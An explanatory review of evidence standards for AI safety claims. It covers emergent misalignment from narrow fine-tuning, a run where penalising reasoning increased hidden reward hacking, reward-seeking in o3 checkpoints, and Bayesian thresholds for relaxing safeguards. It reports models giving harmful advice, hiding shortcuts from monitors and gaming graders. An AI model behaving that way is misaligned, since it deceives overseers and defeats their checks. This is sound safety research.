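Emergent misalignment became widely known through a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. Domingues and colleagues recount that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Some answers told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, or argued for wiping out humanity.

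One such model is enough for an existence claim, and other groups have since produced the effect in several model families and sizes. Training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports can each produce it.

There is also good evidence that the fine-tuning data cause the misalignment. In the benchmark by Domingues and colleagues, the control runs trained on harmless answers to the same prompts showed almost no misalignment. The benchmark also leaves out test questions from the training domain, so a model trained to give bad medical advice doesn't count as broadly misaligned just for giving that advice.

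Zhang and colleagues made two datasets from chemistry questions that people had answered online. One paired each question with its most upvoted answer, and the other with its most downvoted. Fine-tuning on either dataset caused broad misalignment, although the downvoted answers caused more. Some of the effect may therefore come from fine-tuning itself, which can overwrite parts of a model's earlier safety training.

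The benchmark's 104 runs used one seed for each pair of model and dataset. They are good evidence that the effect isn't peculiar to one recipe, but it is much less clear how often the effect occurs when only the seed changes. A developer who fine-tunes a model once and finds no misalignment therefore can't conclude that the recipe is safe.

### Rates that depend on the questions

Published rates of emergent misalignment are hard to compare because they depend heavily on the test. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters on three datasets, producing one misaligned model from each. They tested the same three models on two sets of questions, with the same rule for counting an answer as misaligned:

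| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers, 168 questions | Misaligned answers, 9 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 26.8% | 38.9% |
| Financial advice | 34.5% | 50.7% |
| Extreme sports | 27.3% | 41.7% |

The rates on the shorter test are about one and a half times those on the longer test. A likely reason is that its questions came from a collection of questions that the medical model had already given misaligned answers to. The financial model has the highest rate on both tests, so comparisons between models may be more reliable than the rates themselves.

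Two models with the same rate of misalignment can also misbehave in different ways. Domingues and colleagues measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, with roughly 400 test items for each. They grouped fine-tuned models whose rates on the eight standard questions for emergent misalignment were within five percentage points of each other. Models in the same group had very different profiles across the eight behaviours.

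The standard questions can also miss a problem entirely. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on advice that was appropriate in its own setting. In one case, they trained the models to recommend keeping and sharing research data, then asked about mobile app users' private data. They also paired training advice about animal breeding with questions about gender equality, and advice about animals jumping off cliffs with questions about human safety.

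| Test | Misaligned answers before fine-tuning | Misaligned answers after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 0.6% to 3.4% | 29.2% to 51.1% |
| Privacy | 0.2% to 2.4% | 11.9% to 31.2% |
| Physical safety | 6.3% to 25.8% | 17.0% to 31.4% |
| Eight standard questions | 0% to 0.2% | 0% to 2.0% |

The first three rows show results for models trained on the matching topic, and the last row covers all twelve fine-tuned models. Misalignment on the matching topic rose in all twelve, which is strong evidence that the problem can occur in models of this kind. A developer who used only the standard questions would have found almost nothing wrong with any of them.

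### A recovery that depended on answer length

Several studies have reported that a small amount of good training data quickly reverses emergent misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested this by fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model in three phases. One sequence went from risky financial advice to safe advice and back to risky advice, while the other began and ended with safe advice. The researchers used both a very small adapter and a larger one.

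Training on the risky advice caused misalignment, as earlier work had found. Training on safe advice then appeared to reverse it after only 40 examples, and a second round of risky advice did not bring it back. This suggested that a brief correction could both repair a model and protect it from later risky advice.

Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. This may be because longer answers contain more tokens to learn from, so 40 long answers amount to more training than 40 short ones.

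More seeds would not have exposed this problem, because every new run would have used the same long answers. The study refutes the claim that 40 safe examples are generally enough. It used one base model and a few training sequences, so it can't show how much safe data a developer would need.

### Looking for a warning sign

If an internal change reliably came before misalignment, developers could watch for it and stop training in time. In 2025, Turner and colleagues described a sharp transition from aligned to misaligned behaviour, along with a sudden turn in the path of the adapter's weights. Rao and colleagues looked for the same turn by comparing the weights at each step with those five steps earlier and five steps later:

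turn = cos(vₜ₋₅ − vₜ, vₜ₊₅ − vₜ)

Here vₜ is the list of adapter weights at step t. The result is −1 if the weights keep moving in a straight line and +1 if they reverse direction completely.

With the small adapter, the measure spiked at about step 200 of the first phase, but the spike didn't match the rise in misalignment and didn't recur in later phases. The measure also rose and fell repeatedly, regardless of whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. Rao and colleagues conclude that neither this measure nor gradient size reliably predicted when misalignment would begin.

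That conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence is limited. The paper compares the spike from the small adapter with misalignment scores from the larger one, although the onset could differ between the two. Rao and colleagues also measured misalignment at only one in every 25 checkpoints.

A few failures can refute the claim that a warning sign always works, but they are weak evidence of how often it works. A warning sign that is correct in 90% of runs would still have about a one-in-three chance of failing at least once in four runs.

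Zhang and colleagues studied the timing of misalignment by comparing it with the training loss. In most of their runs, misalignment increased steadily as the loss on the fine-tuning data fell. This is compatible with a sharp transition, because if the loss drops quickly over a few steps, misalignment can rise smoothly as the loss falls and still appear suddenly when plotted against training steps.

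One experiment tested whether a different learning-rate schedule could produce a model that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned. It compared several schedules on one model and one dataset, looking for pairs of runs in which the run with the lower loss also had the better alignment score. The largest advantage found shrank as more test questions were used, which is what evaluation noise would produce. The experiment therefore found no promising schedule, but results from one model and one dataset can't rule one out.

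The same study did find that the model's internal activity in response to a question, measured before fine-tuning, explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions in later alignment scores. This could help a developer choose which questions to test, but it doesn't predict when misalignment will begin or whether a new run will become misaligned.

#### Shared attention heads

Evidence about the internal causes of misalignment is stronger for finished models. Haseeb and Tahir ranked 368 attention heads in each of their three misaligned models by how strongly each head pushed the model's activity in a direction associated with misaligned answers. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. If the rankings were unrelated, the chance that any head would be in all three top fives would be about 1 in 1,000.

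Replacing the output of each model's top five heads with the same heads' output from the original model reduced misalignment on the nine-question test. It fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model. In each model, this reduced misalignment more than replacing any of ten random sets of heads from the same layers did.

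With ten random sets, the smallest possible p-value for one model is 1/11, or about 0.09. If the chosen heads were no better than random ones, three independent successes would have a probability of (1/11)³, or about 0.0008. This is good evidence that the heads contribute to misalignment in these three models. But all three started from the same pretrained weights, so they are closer to one observation than to three for a claim about language models in general.

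### A penalty on written reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes what happened when a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally acted on a model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

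| Measure | Change during the run |
|---|---|
| Frequency of terms related to hacking | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The 61% fall in the use of these terms doesn't mean that the model openly described 61% fewer hacks. If the 26% rise means that hacks increased from 100 to 126, then unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, and openly mentioned ones fell from about 89 to 80, a drop of only 10%. The model may have used fewer of these terms per hack, or discussed fewer shortcuts that it didn't take.

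Google compared this run with a similar one in which the reasoning was no longer visible. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in the second run, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall in the first. But with only one run of each kind, no statistical test can separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the seed.

The causal claim is still credible because penalising certain statements in training should directly make them less likely, and it would be surprising if another seed reversed this. But this mechanism doesn't predict the size of the change, so the 61% describes only this run.

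The increase in unmentioned hacks is harder to attribute to the penalty. A model may also describe its shortcuts less with practice, and the comparison Cheng quotes covers only how often the two runs mentioned hacking. The case firmly supports the existence claim that hidden hacking can increase while visible signs of it decrease. Google cites it as an example of why it avoids penalising what models write in their reasoning.

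### Reward-seeking during one o3 run

Reinforcement learning may also teach a model to do whatever it believes earns reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its answers during training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour.

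Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They used checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards completing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, while the other's said the reverse.

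Both copies then did a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often they broke it.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards task completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Within each checkpoint, this is an experiment, because the copies differ only in the documents they trained on. The 78-point difference is strong evidence that beliefs about the grader affected how the late checkpoint behaved.

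The claim that this effect grew during training depends on comparing the two checkpoints. The difference increased by 62 points, with a standard error of about 4.5 points if sampling is the only source of noise. The paper's error bars cover sampling noise but not variation between repeated fine-tunings. If each of the four rates comes from a single fine-tuned copy, as the sample sizes suggest, that variation would need a standard deviation of about 16 points for chance to plausibly explain the increase. Variation that large occurred between seeds in the study of Greek reasoning, where the model sometimes left out the requested answer line.

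A second set of tests makes chance a less likely explanation. Højmark and colleagues used documents about coding style, such as whether the grader or users preferred double quotes, and averaged the results over 14 coding evaluations. The tendency to follow the grader's preference generally increased during the run, though not equally in every evaluation. When the documents contrasted two authorities other than the grader, the effect stayed flat or changed comparatively little. This counts against the explanation that later checkpoints learn more from any documents.

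All these checkpoints come from one reinforcement-learning run. They support the paper's conclusion that such training *can* increase reward-seeking, but not a claim about how often it does so or when the increase begins. Højmark and colleagues also expect reward-seeking to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning, but testing that prediction requires new runs.

A separate experiment compared an open 120-billion-parameter model with a version of it that had been trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 points in the original model and 86 in the cheating version. This is better evidence of causation because the training differed by design, but it is evidence about explicit training to cheat, not ordinary reinforcement learning.

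#### Theory and evidence from other models

A mathematical theory could help determine whether the o3 result should recur. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, Van der Weij and colleagues (2026) predict that training on more varied tasks, with the amount of computing fixed, favours strategies that work across many of them, such as seeking reward.

Researchers could test this on small models by changing only the variety of tasks and training several seeds at each level. They could then measure reward-seeking with contrasting documents, as in the o3 study. If the prediction is correct, reward-seeking should increase with variety. If it increases with the amount of training but not with variety, that result would count against the theory, even though it would match the o3 trend.

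Reinforcement learning may not always be the main influence on a model's safety-relevant properties. In an informal research update, a Google DeepMind team attributes most of these properties in Gemini models to pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. The team explicitly does not extend this claim to other model families and notes that it may not hold for future Gemini versions. The finding is compatible with the o3 study, which followed a different model during a run without safety training.

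### A prediction that held with new seeds

Some claims about training have passed repeated tests. One concerns training without an answer key, where a model answers the same question several times and training rewards the answers that agree with the majority. This can make the model collapse onto its first majority answer, even if that answer is wrong. A correct answer may then disappear from the model's responses, so a later check can't recover it.

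Developers can counter this with exploration, which here means any part of the training objective that keeps the model's answers varied. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculated how strong it needs to be. For a question with n possible answers and one simple form of reward and exploration, they derived two boundaries:

lower boundary = 1/n

upper boundary = n / (4(n − 1))

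With ten possible answers, the boundaries are 0.10 and 0.28. The model should collapse below 0.10, and even a collapsed model should recover above 0.28. Between these values, the outcome depends on where the model starts.

Hwang and Hwang tested boundaries of this kind on a small network and on a language model answering multiple-choice questions. Every run that started with varied answers collapsed below the lower boundary, and no run stayed collapsed above the upper one. The exceptions they name are a setting where even varied answers met their definition of collapse and some runs that became unstable when exploration was very strong.

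They then repeated the tests in 132 runs with new seeds and got the same result. If these runs are independent, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate of violations is 2.2%. The bound applies to the mix of settings they tested. Runs close to a boundary test the theory harder than runs far from one, so the rate could be higher if all the runs were close to a boundary.

The theory's prediction also held for a language model that wrote full solutions to mathematics problems. Hwang and Hwang rewarded rare answers with a bonus of strength 0.6, added either before or after the step that rescales the rewards. They had calculated that preventing collapse would take a strength of about 0.51 if the bonus was added before this step and about 1.4 if it was added after. A bonus of 0.6 should therefore prevent collapse only if added before rescaling.

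| Bonus for rare answers | Seeds | Share of eligible problems that collapsed by step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 66% to 79% |
| Added before rescaling | 6 | 0% to 2% |
| Added after rescaling | 5 | 62% to 77% |

The results for the two positions don't overlap, which gives a permutation p-value of 2/462, or about 0.004. Five or six runs were enough because the effect was very large and the theory had specified its direction. The experiment covers one model family and 128 problems, so the exact thresholds may not apply elsewhere.

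The bonus that prevented collapse also lowered the share of individual answers that were correct from 48.1% to 36.5%. However, it raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 32 attempts from 56% to 71%.

A few runs would not be enough when exploration is between the theory's two boundaries. In that range, the outcome depended on the seed, the starting point, the learning rate and the optimizer, so a developer would need repeated runs to estimate how often a model collapses.

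## What evidence a safety decision should require

The number of runs a developer needs depends on the decision as well as the claim. Suppose a developer trains a model five times with a new recipe, finds no hidden reward hacking in any run, and considers ending an expensive monitoring programme. Five runs can be plenty for a paper about average loss, but whether they justify ending the monitoring depends on how much harm could result if a sixth run produced a model with hidden reward hacking and nobody was monitoring it.

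### A worked decision

Suppose that relaxing the safeguard costs 20 units if the next run fails, and that keeping it costs 1 unit if the next run would have been fine anyway. If p is the chance of failure, relaxing has the lower expected cost when

20 × p < 1 × (1 − p)

The developer should therefore relax the safeguard only if p is below 1/21, or about 4.8%.

Estimating the failure rate p requires a prior, meaning what the developer believed about p before seeing the runs. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. With that prior, the chance that the next run fails after n clean runs is 1/(n + 2).

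| Clean runs | Chance that the next run fails | Expected cost of relaxing | Expected cost of keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 14% | 2.9 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 8% | 1.7 | 0.92 |
| 19 | 4.8% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 40 | 2.4% | 0.48 | 0.98 |

After five clean runs, the expected loss from relaxing the safeguard is still more than three times the loss from keeping it, and the two become equal after 19 clean runs. Being 95% confident that at least 95% of seeds are clean would take 59 clean runs. The decision needs fewer because it depends on the expected failure rate rather than a cautious upper bound on that rate.

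One failed run is enough to justify a precaution with the same costs. With f failures in n runs, the chance that the next run fails is (f + 1)/(n + 2), which is 29% for one failure in five runs and 9% for one in 20. The developer would break even on the precaution at one failure in 40 runs.

The bad run has to be real, so it needs to be documented. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a reproduced failure multiplies the odds of a real problem by 1 divided by the false-positive rate. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that a recipe can produce hidden reward hacking. A confirmed case raises that chance to 17% if the check has a false-positive rate of 5%, which is enough to justify the precaution, but only to 2% if the rate is 50%, which is not enough.

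When runs are few, seeing a failure is also more informative than seeing none. Suppose a training recipe fails in either 10% or 5% of runs. Seeing no failures in five runs multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.76, while seeing one failure multiplies them by 1.6.

The comparison changes with large samples. Kaur calculates that, when comparing harm rates of 1% and 0.5% over 520 prompts, finding no harmful answers provides 1.4 times as much evidence as finding exactly one. But both results favour the lower rate, because the higher rate predicts about five harmful answers.

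### How far the answer depends on its assumptions

The uniform prior is pessimistic, since it gives only a 1% chance that the failure rate is 1% or less. A developer with good reasons to expect a low failure rate would need fewer runs. But *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, explains that assessors can rarely justify a complete prior. They may be able to defend only a partial statement, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

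Conservative Bayesian inference starts from such a partial statement and assumes the worst about everything that statement leaves open. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the worst-case probability that a program will keep working after a given record of successes and failures. Applying this result to training runs, with the costs above, gives the third row of this table.

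| Belief before the runs | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| Every failure rate is equally plausible | 19 |
| Even chance that the recipe never fails; otherwise every rate is equally plausible | 3 |
| Even chance that the failure rate is at most 1%; the worst case otherwise | 7 |
| Nothing; the worst case throughout | No number is enough |

The number of runs required ranges from three to infinitely many depending on the prior, so a developer who relies on a favourable prior should publish it and the evidence for it.

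**Comparable runs.** The calculation treats the next run as one more draw from the same population, but runs that share a pretrained model or a dataset may succeed or fail together. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) studies a simple form of this problem in software, in which one failure can make the next more or less likely. According to Salako and Muhammad, even small departures from independence can greatly change a conservative assessment.

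A change in the recipe can matter more than correlation. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the next run differs from the earlier ones in a way that makes them uninformative, and that its chance of failure would then be 50%. This possibility alone contributes 5 percentage points to p, so p stays above the 4.8% threshold however many clean runs the developer collects.

A safety decision should require evidence that the test finds failures, because a run counts as clean only if the developer would have noticed a problem. If the test catches half of all failing runs, the break-even point rises from 19 clean runs to about 40. Kaur recommends a positive control, in which the test is run on a model known to have the problem. Laboratories often build such models, Kaur writes, but almost none report how often their tests detect the problem in them. The eight standard questions for emergent misalignment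 would have done badly on the models fine-tuned on advice that was appropriate in its original setting.

Suppose wrongly relaxing a safeguard is L times as bad as keeping it unnecessarily. With a uniform prior, the break-even point is L − 1 clean runs. A developer who sets L at 5 needs four clean runs and a regulator who sets it at 100 needs 99, so they could agree about every experiment and still disagree about whether to relax the safeguard. The developer gains from relaxing it while other people may bear much of the harm, which is a good reason for someone outside the company to review the choice of L.

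Kaur applies the same reasoning to tests of a single model. With a cost ratio of 100 and even prior odds, distinguishing a harm rate of 1% from 0.5% takes 915 clean answers, and distinguishing rates a hundred times lower takes about 92,000. These answers can help justify releasing that model, but they provide no evidence about how the recipe would behave with another seed.

### What existing proposals leave open

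*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that papers state which behaviour they explain, how well the explanation fits, and whether other explanations fit equally well. It also recommends reporting how uncertain the result is, which null models it beats, and how far the claim extends.

The recommendations exempt exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses. They offer variation between seeds as only one of several ways to express uncertainty, so a paper based on a single training run could satisfy them. They also don't specify how much uncertainty is acceptable for a given decision.

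Under Ootani's protocol for addressing the missing runs, researchers report success rates over many seeds, fix and report the hardware settings, pair runs by seed, and treat a dramatic result from one run as a hypothesis to test. Ootani considers this advice valid at any scale, but developed it on a model that trains in about a minute, and it includes no alternative for models too expensive to retrain. Fixing the hardware makes a comparison fairer, but the fixed setting is itself one random draw, since some seeds changed outcome between processors.

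Mahale proposes a pass mark for explanations that a company files with a regulator. The company lists every analysis a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each choice, and publishes a program that turns each result into a claim. The most common claim is acceptable at tolerance α if at least a fraction 1 − α of the results yield it. The loosest tolerance Mahale considered requires 80% agreement, but the circuits in GPT-2 small reached only 41%.

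This criterion is practical because the regulator doesn't have to decide which analysis is right. But agreement between analyses doesn't show that a claim is true. In Mahale's data, random circuits with 1,000 or more connections always produced the same claim, so they would pass with a perfect score. A null model would expose this, so the two proposals work better together. The criterion also covers different analyses of only one finished model, so for a claim about training, the company would have to repeat the analyses on models trained from several seeds.

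*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on who checks the evidence. It begins with the conflicting accounts of how networks combine shuffles, both of which had passed peer review. It proposes a public platform where researchers would keep posting replications, failures and criticisms after publication, and where good practices could develop into guidelines. These records could help a developer set priors, which requires knowing how often similar claims have failed. The paper leaves specific guidelines for later and warns that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

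A safety case combines many kinds of evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and sorted the evidence into seven types, such as tests, expert judgement, formal proofs and analyses of a model's internal mechanisms. Many of the safety cases did not specify whether their evidence was independent or reproducible, or how much it covered, and they often defined acceptable levels of risk vaguely.

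Lee and colleagues want each safety case to state its thresholds, its standards for evidence and the changes that would require a new assessment. Yet in one of their examples, a system counts as acceptable because its estimated risk score of 0.18 is below a limit of 0.25, and they give no uncertainty interval for the estimate. If the score came from three runs, the true value could easily be above the limit.

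### What developers and regulators ask for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers who sign the code must submit a safety and security report before releasing a model, and update the report as risks change. It covers the model's behaviour, the developer's analysis of risks and the results of external evaluations.

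Developers' policies have moved in a similar direction. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy defined capability levels and the safeguards required at each. Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put those safeguards in place. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on risk reports and their external review. Since April 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to request such a review and approve the reviewers, as Anthropic notes in its changelog.

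Outsiders who check a report need a standard to judge it by. Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) proposed that evaluations under the AI Act should have internal validity (they measure what they are meant to), external validity (the results hold outside the test), reproducibility and portability. No standards for the quality of such evaluations existed at the time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) still found no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing the most advanced systems.

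If the criteria aren't fixed in advance, the decision depends on judgement when delay is most expensive. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer's framework for this reason. The framework lists ways to test safeguards but doesn't commit the company to using them, and it leaves the final judgement to an internal advisory group.

Financial auditing offers a precedent for more specific rules. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) notes that auditors grade their standards of evidence by materiality, or how much an error would matter to people who rely on the accounts. Standards for training claims could likewise depend on how much harm a wrong claim could do.

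### A proposed minimum for each kind of claim

The table below is this reference's own proposal, and no regulator or standards body has adopted it. The last column uses the 20-to-1 loss ratio and uniform prior from the worked decision. The middle column assumes that an unnecessary change to training causes a loss of 5 units instead of 1, because the change can delay work or create a new problem. With that larger loss, a change is worthwhile if the chance of failure is above 20%.

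| Kind of claim | To raise a concern | To change training | To relax a safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | One run, with saved checkpoints and a check for bugs and scoring errors | The same, plus a second measure and a control run or null model | Never enough: one safe run shows only that safe runs can happen |
| Frequency | One confirmed bad run | At least one failure in five runs | 19 comparable clean runs and a test that catches known failures |
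| Timing or order | One run, dated to the gap between checkpoints | Five runs and a continuous metric | 20 runs, with testing from the earliest date seen in any of them |
| Cause | A link that remains after removing shared trends, or one intervention | An intervention during training in five pairs of runs, with a sham control | Two unrelated interventions that agree, then 19 clean runs with the cause removed |
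| Prediction | A rule that fits existing runs | A rule registered in advance that beats a simple alternative on a new recipe or size | 19 registered successes on comparable new recipes or sizes |

All the numbers should change with the prior and the consequences of a wrong decision. For a claim about frequency, a single bad run would also exceed the 20% threshold, with an estimated failure rate of 67%. But that estimate would come largely from the uniform prior, and four more runs would make it depend more on evidence.

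The standard for timing comes from ranking runs by when they make the transition. If the next run is comparable to the n already observed, it is equally likely to take any place in the order, so the chance that it makes the transition first is 1/(n + 1). A developer who starts testing at the earliest transition date seen in five runs has a 17% chance of starting too late, compared with 4.8% for 20 runs. This calculation doesn't assume that transition dates follow a bell curve, and a run that never makes the transition counts as late.

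Even perfect evidence that A causes B doesn't show that removing A makes a model safe, because something else might also cause B. For causal claims, the evidence required in the last column is therefore runs without B after the developer has removed A.

Of the safety claims examined earlier, only the theory of how much exploration prevents collapse comes close to meeting the standard in the last column, and only for small experiments like those in the study. The o3 results justify concern about reward-seeking and testing other runs for it. The claim that 40 safe examples repair a misaligned model would not have justified removing any safeguard.

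A comparison of two runs was enough evidence to remove the accidental penalty on written reasoning, because removing it had almost no downside. This example shows why the downsides of a decision matter more than the column headings when setting how much evidence to require.

### When nobody can repeat the run

An obvious objection is that no developer will train its largest model 19 times. There are four partial substitutes.

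A developer can save a checkpoint partway through a run and continue training from it several times, each with a different data order. Ten branches from the 90% point take as much compute as one full run. Like the repeated final stretches of training described earlier, they miss any variation that arises before the split. If the decision concerns only the fine-tuning of one existing pretrained model, branches from that model are the right replicates, because all future runs will start from the same weights.

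Partial reinitialisation means resetting a pretrained model's top layers and retraining it with many seeds, as Zhao and colleagues did in their exam experiment. It takes little enough compute that researchers can run enough seeds to see whether outcomes split into groups. But the copies still share their lower layers, and relearning a damaged skill may differ from learning it for the first time. The retraining in that experiment was also too limited to restore the original model's full exam performance, so its success rates can't be used as estimates for complete runs.

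Training many small models with the same recipe captures every source of randomness, but only in models smaller than the one the decision concerns. The developer should train models of several sizes and report, for each size, the share of runs that fail and how badly they fail, since one can change without the other. Small models can't reveal a failure that requires an ability they lack. A steady trend across sizes is reassuring, but it may not continue at the next larger size.

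A safety decision should require predictions registered before the next training run. Developers keep training new large models and can test a forecast on each one. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) shows how this could work. The researchers publicly fixed their protocol before measuring how alignment training affects models of different sizes, and they plot every run. When a run with 72 billion parameters failed to load, they repeated it with the same seed, as the protocol required. Without such a rule, a developer could dismiss an unwelcome result as a technical failure.

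Of these substitutes, only registered predictions use complete runs at full size, but they accumulate slowly. Even after five successes in a row, the next prediction has a 14% chance of failing, and the training recipe will usually have changed between runs.

The substitutes miss different things, so agreement among them is stronger evidence than many repetitions of one. But the full-size run could still differ from them in some important way, and as calculated above, a 10% chance of that can be enough to rule out relaxing a safeguard completely.

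A developer can instead reduce the harm a mistake would cause. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method for self-driving cars that limits early use and expands it as evidence of safe operation accumulates. Similarly, a developer could relax a safeguard for a small group of users and remain able to restore it immediately. If this cut the harm from an error from 20 units to 5 while preserving the benefit, the break-even point would fall from 19 clean runs to four. Safe operation during the trial is evidence about the deployed model, but the next training run would need its own assessment.

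### Whether strict standards delay action

The opposite objection is that strict standards give developers an excuse to ignore warnings. This would be a serious problem if the same standard applied to every decision. Suppose a dangerous behaviour appears in 30% of runs. With the losses assumed here, that is more than six times the rate that justifies a precaution. But a company that did five runs and acted only if all of them showed the behaviour would act just 0.2% of the time.

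The proposed table avoids this by letting one confirmed bad run raise a concern and justify a minor precaution, such as extra monitoring or a short delay. The developer can train more models in the meantime. Strict rules also shouldn't limit the search for problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that loosely structured attempts to make a model misbehave remain essential for finding failures that standard tests miss.

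Acting on weak evidence can also do harm. If a developer runs ten independent checks on a harmless training recipe, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. A developer who hastily responds to signs of reward hacking by penalising the model's written reasoning can teach the model to hide the hacking. Developers should therefore begin with precautions that are easy to reverse, and change training only when the evidence of a problem is stronger.

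Precautions may also outlast their usefulness. Under the uniform prior, a safeguard introduced after a single bad run could be removed only after 39 clean runs, and a large model may never be trained that many times. The developer can shorten the wait by finding the cause of the failure and showing that removing that cause prevents a recurrence. When introducing a precaution, the developer should write down what evidence would justify ending it, so that the later decision doesn't depend on a wish to save money or a reluctance to take responsibility.
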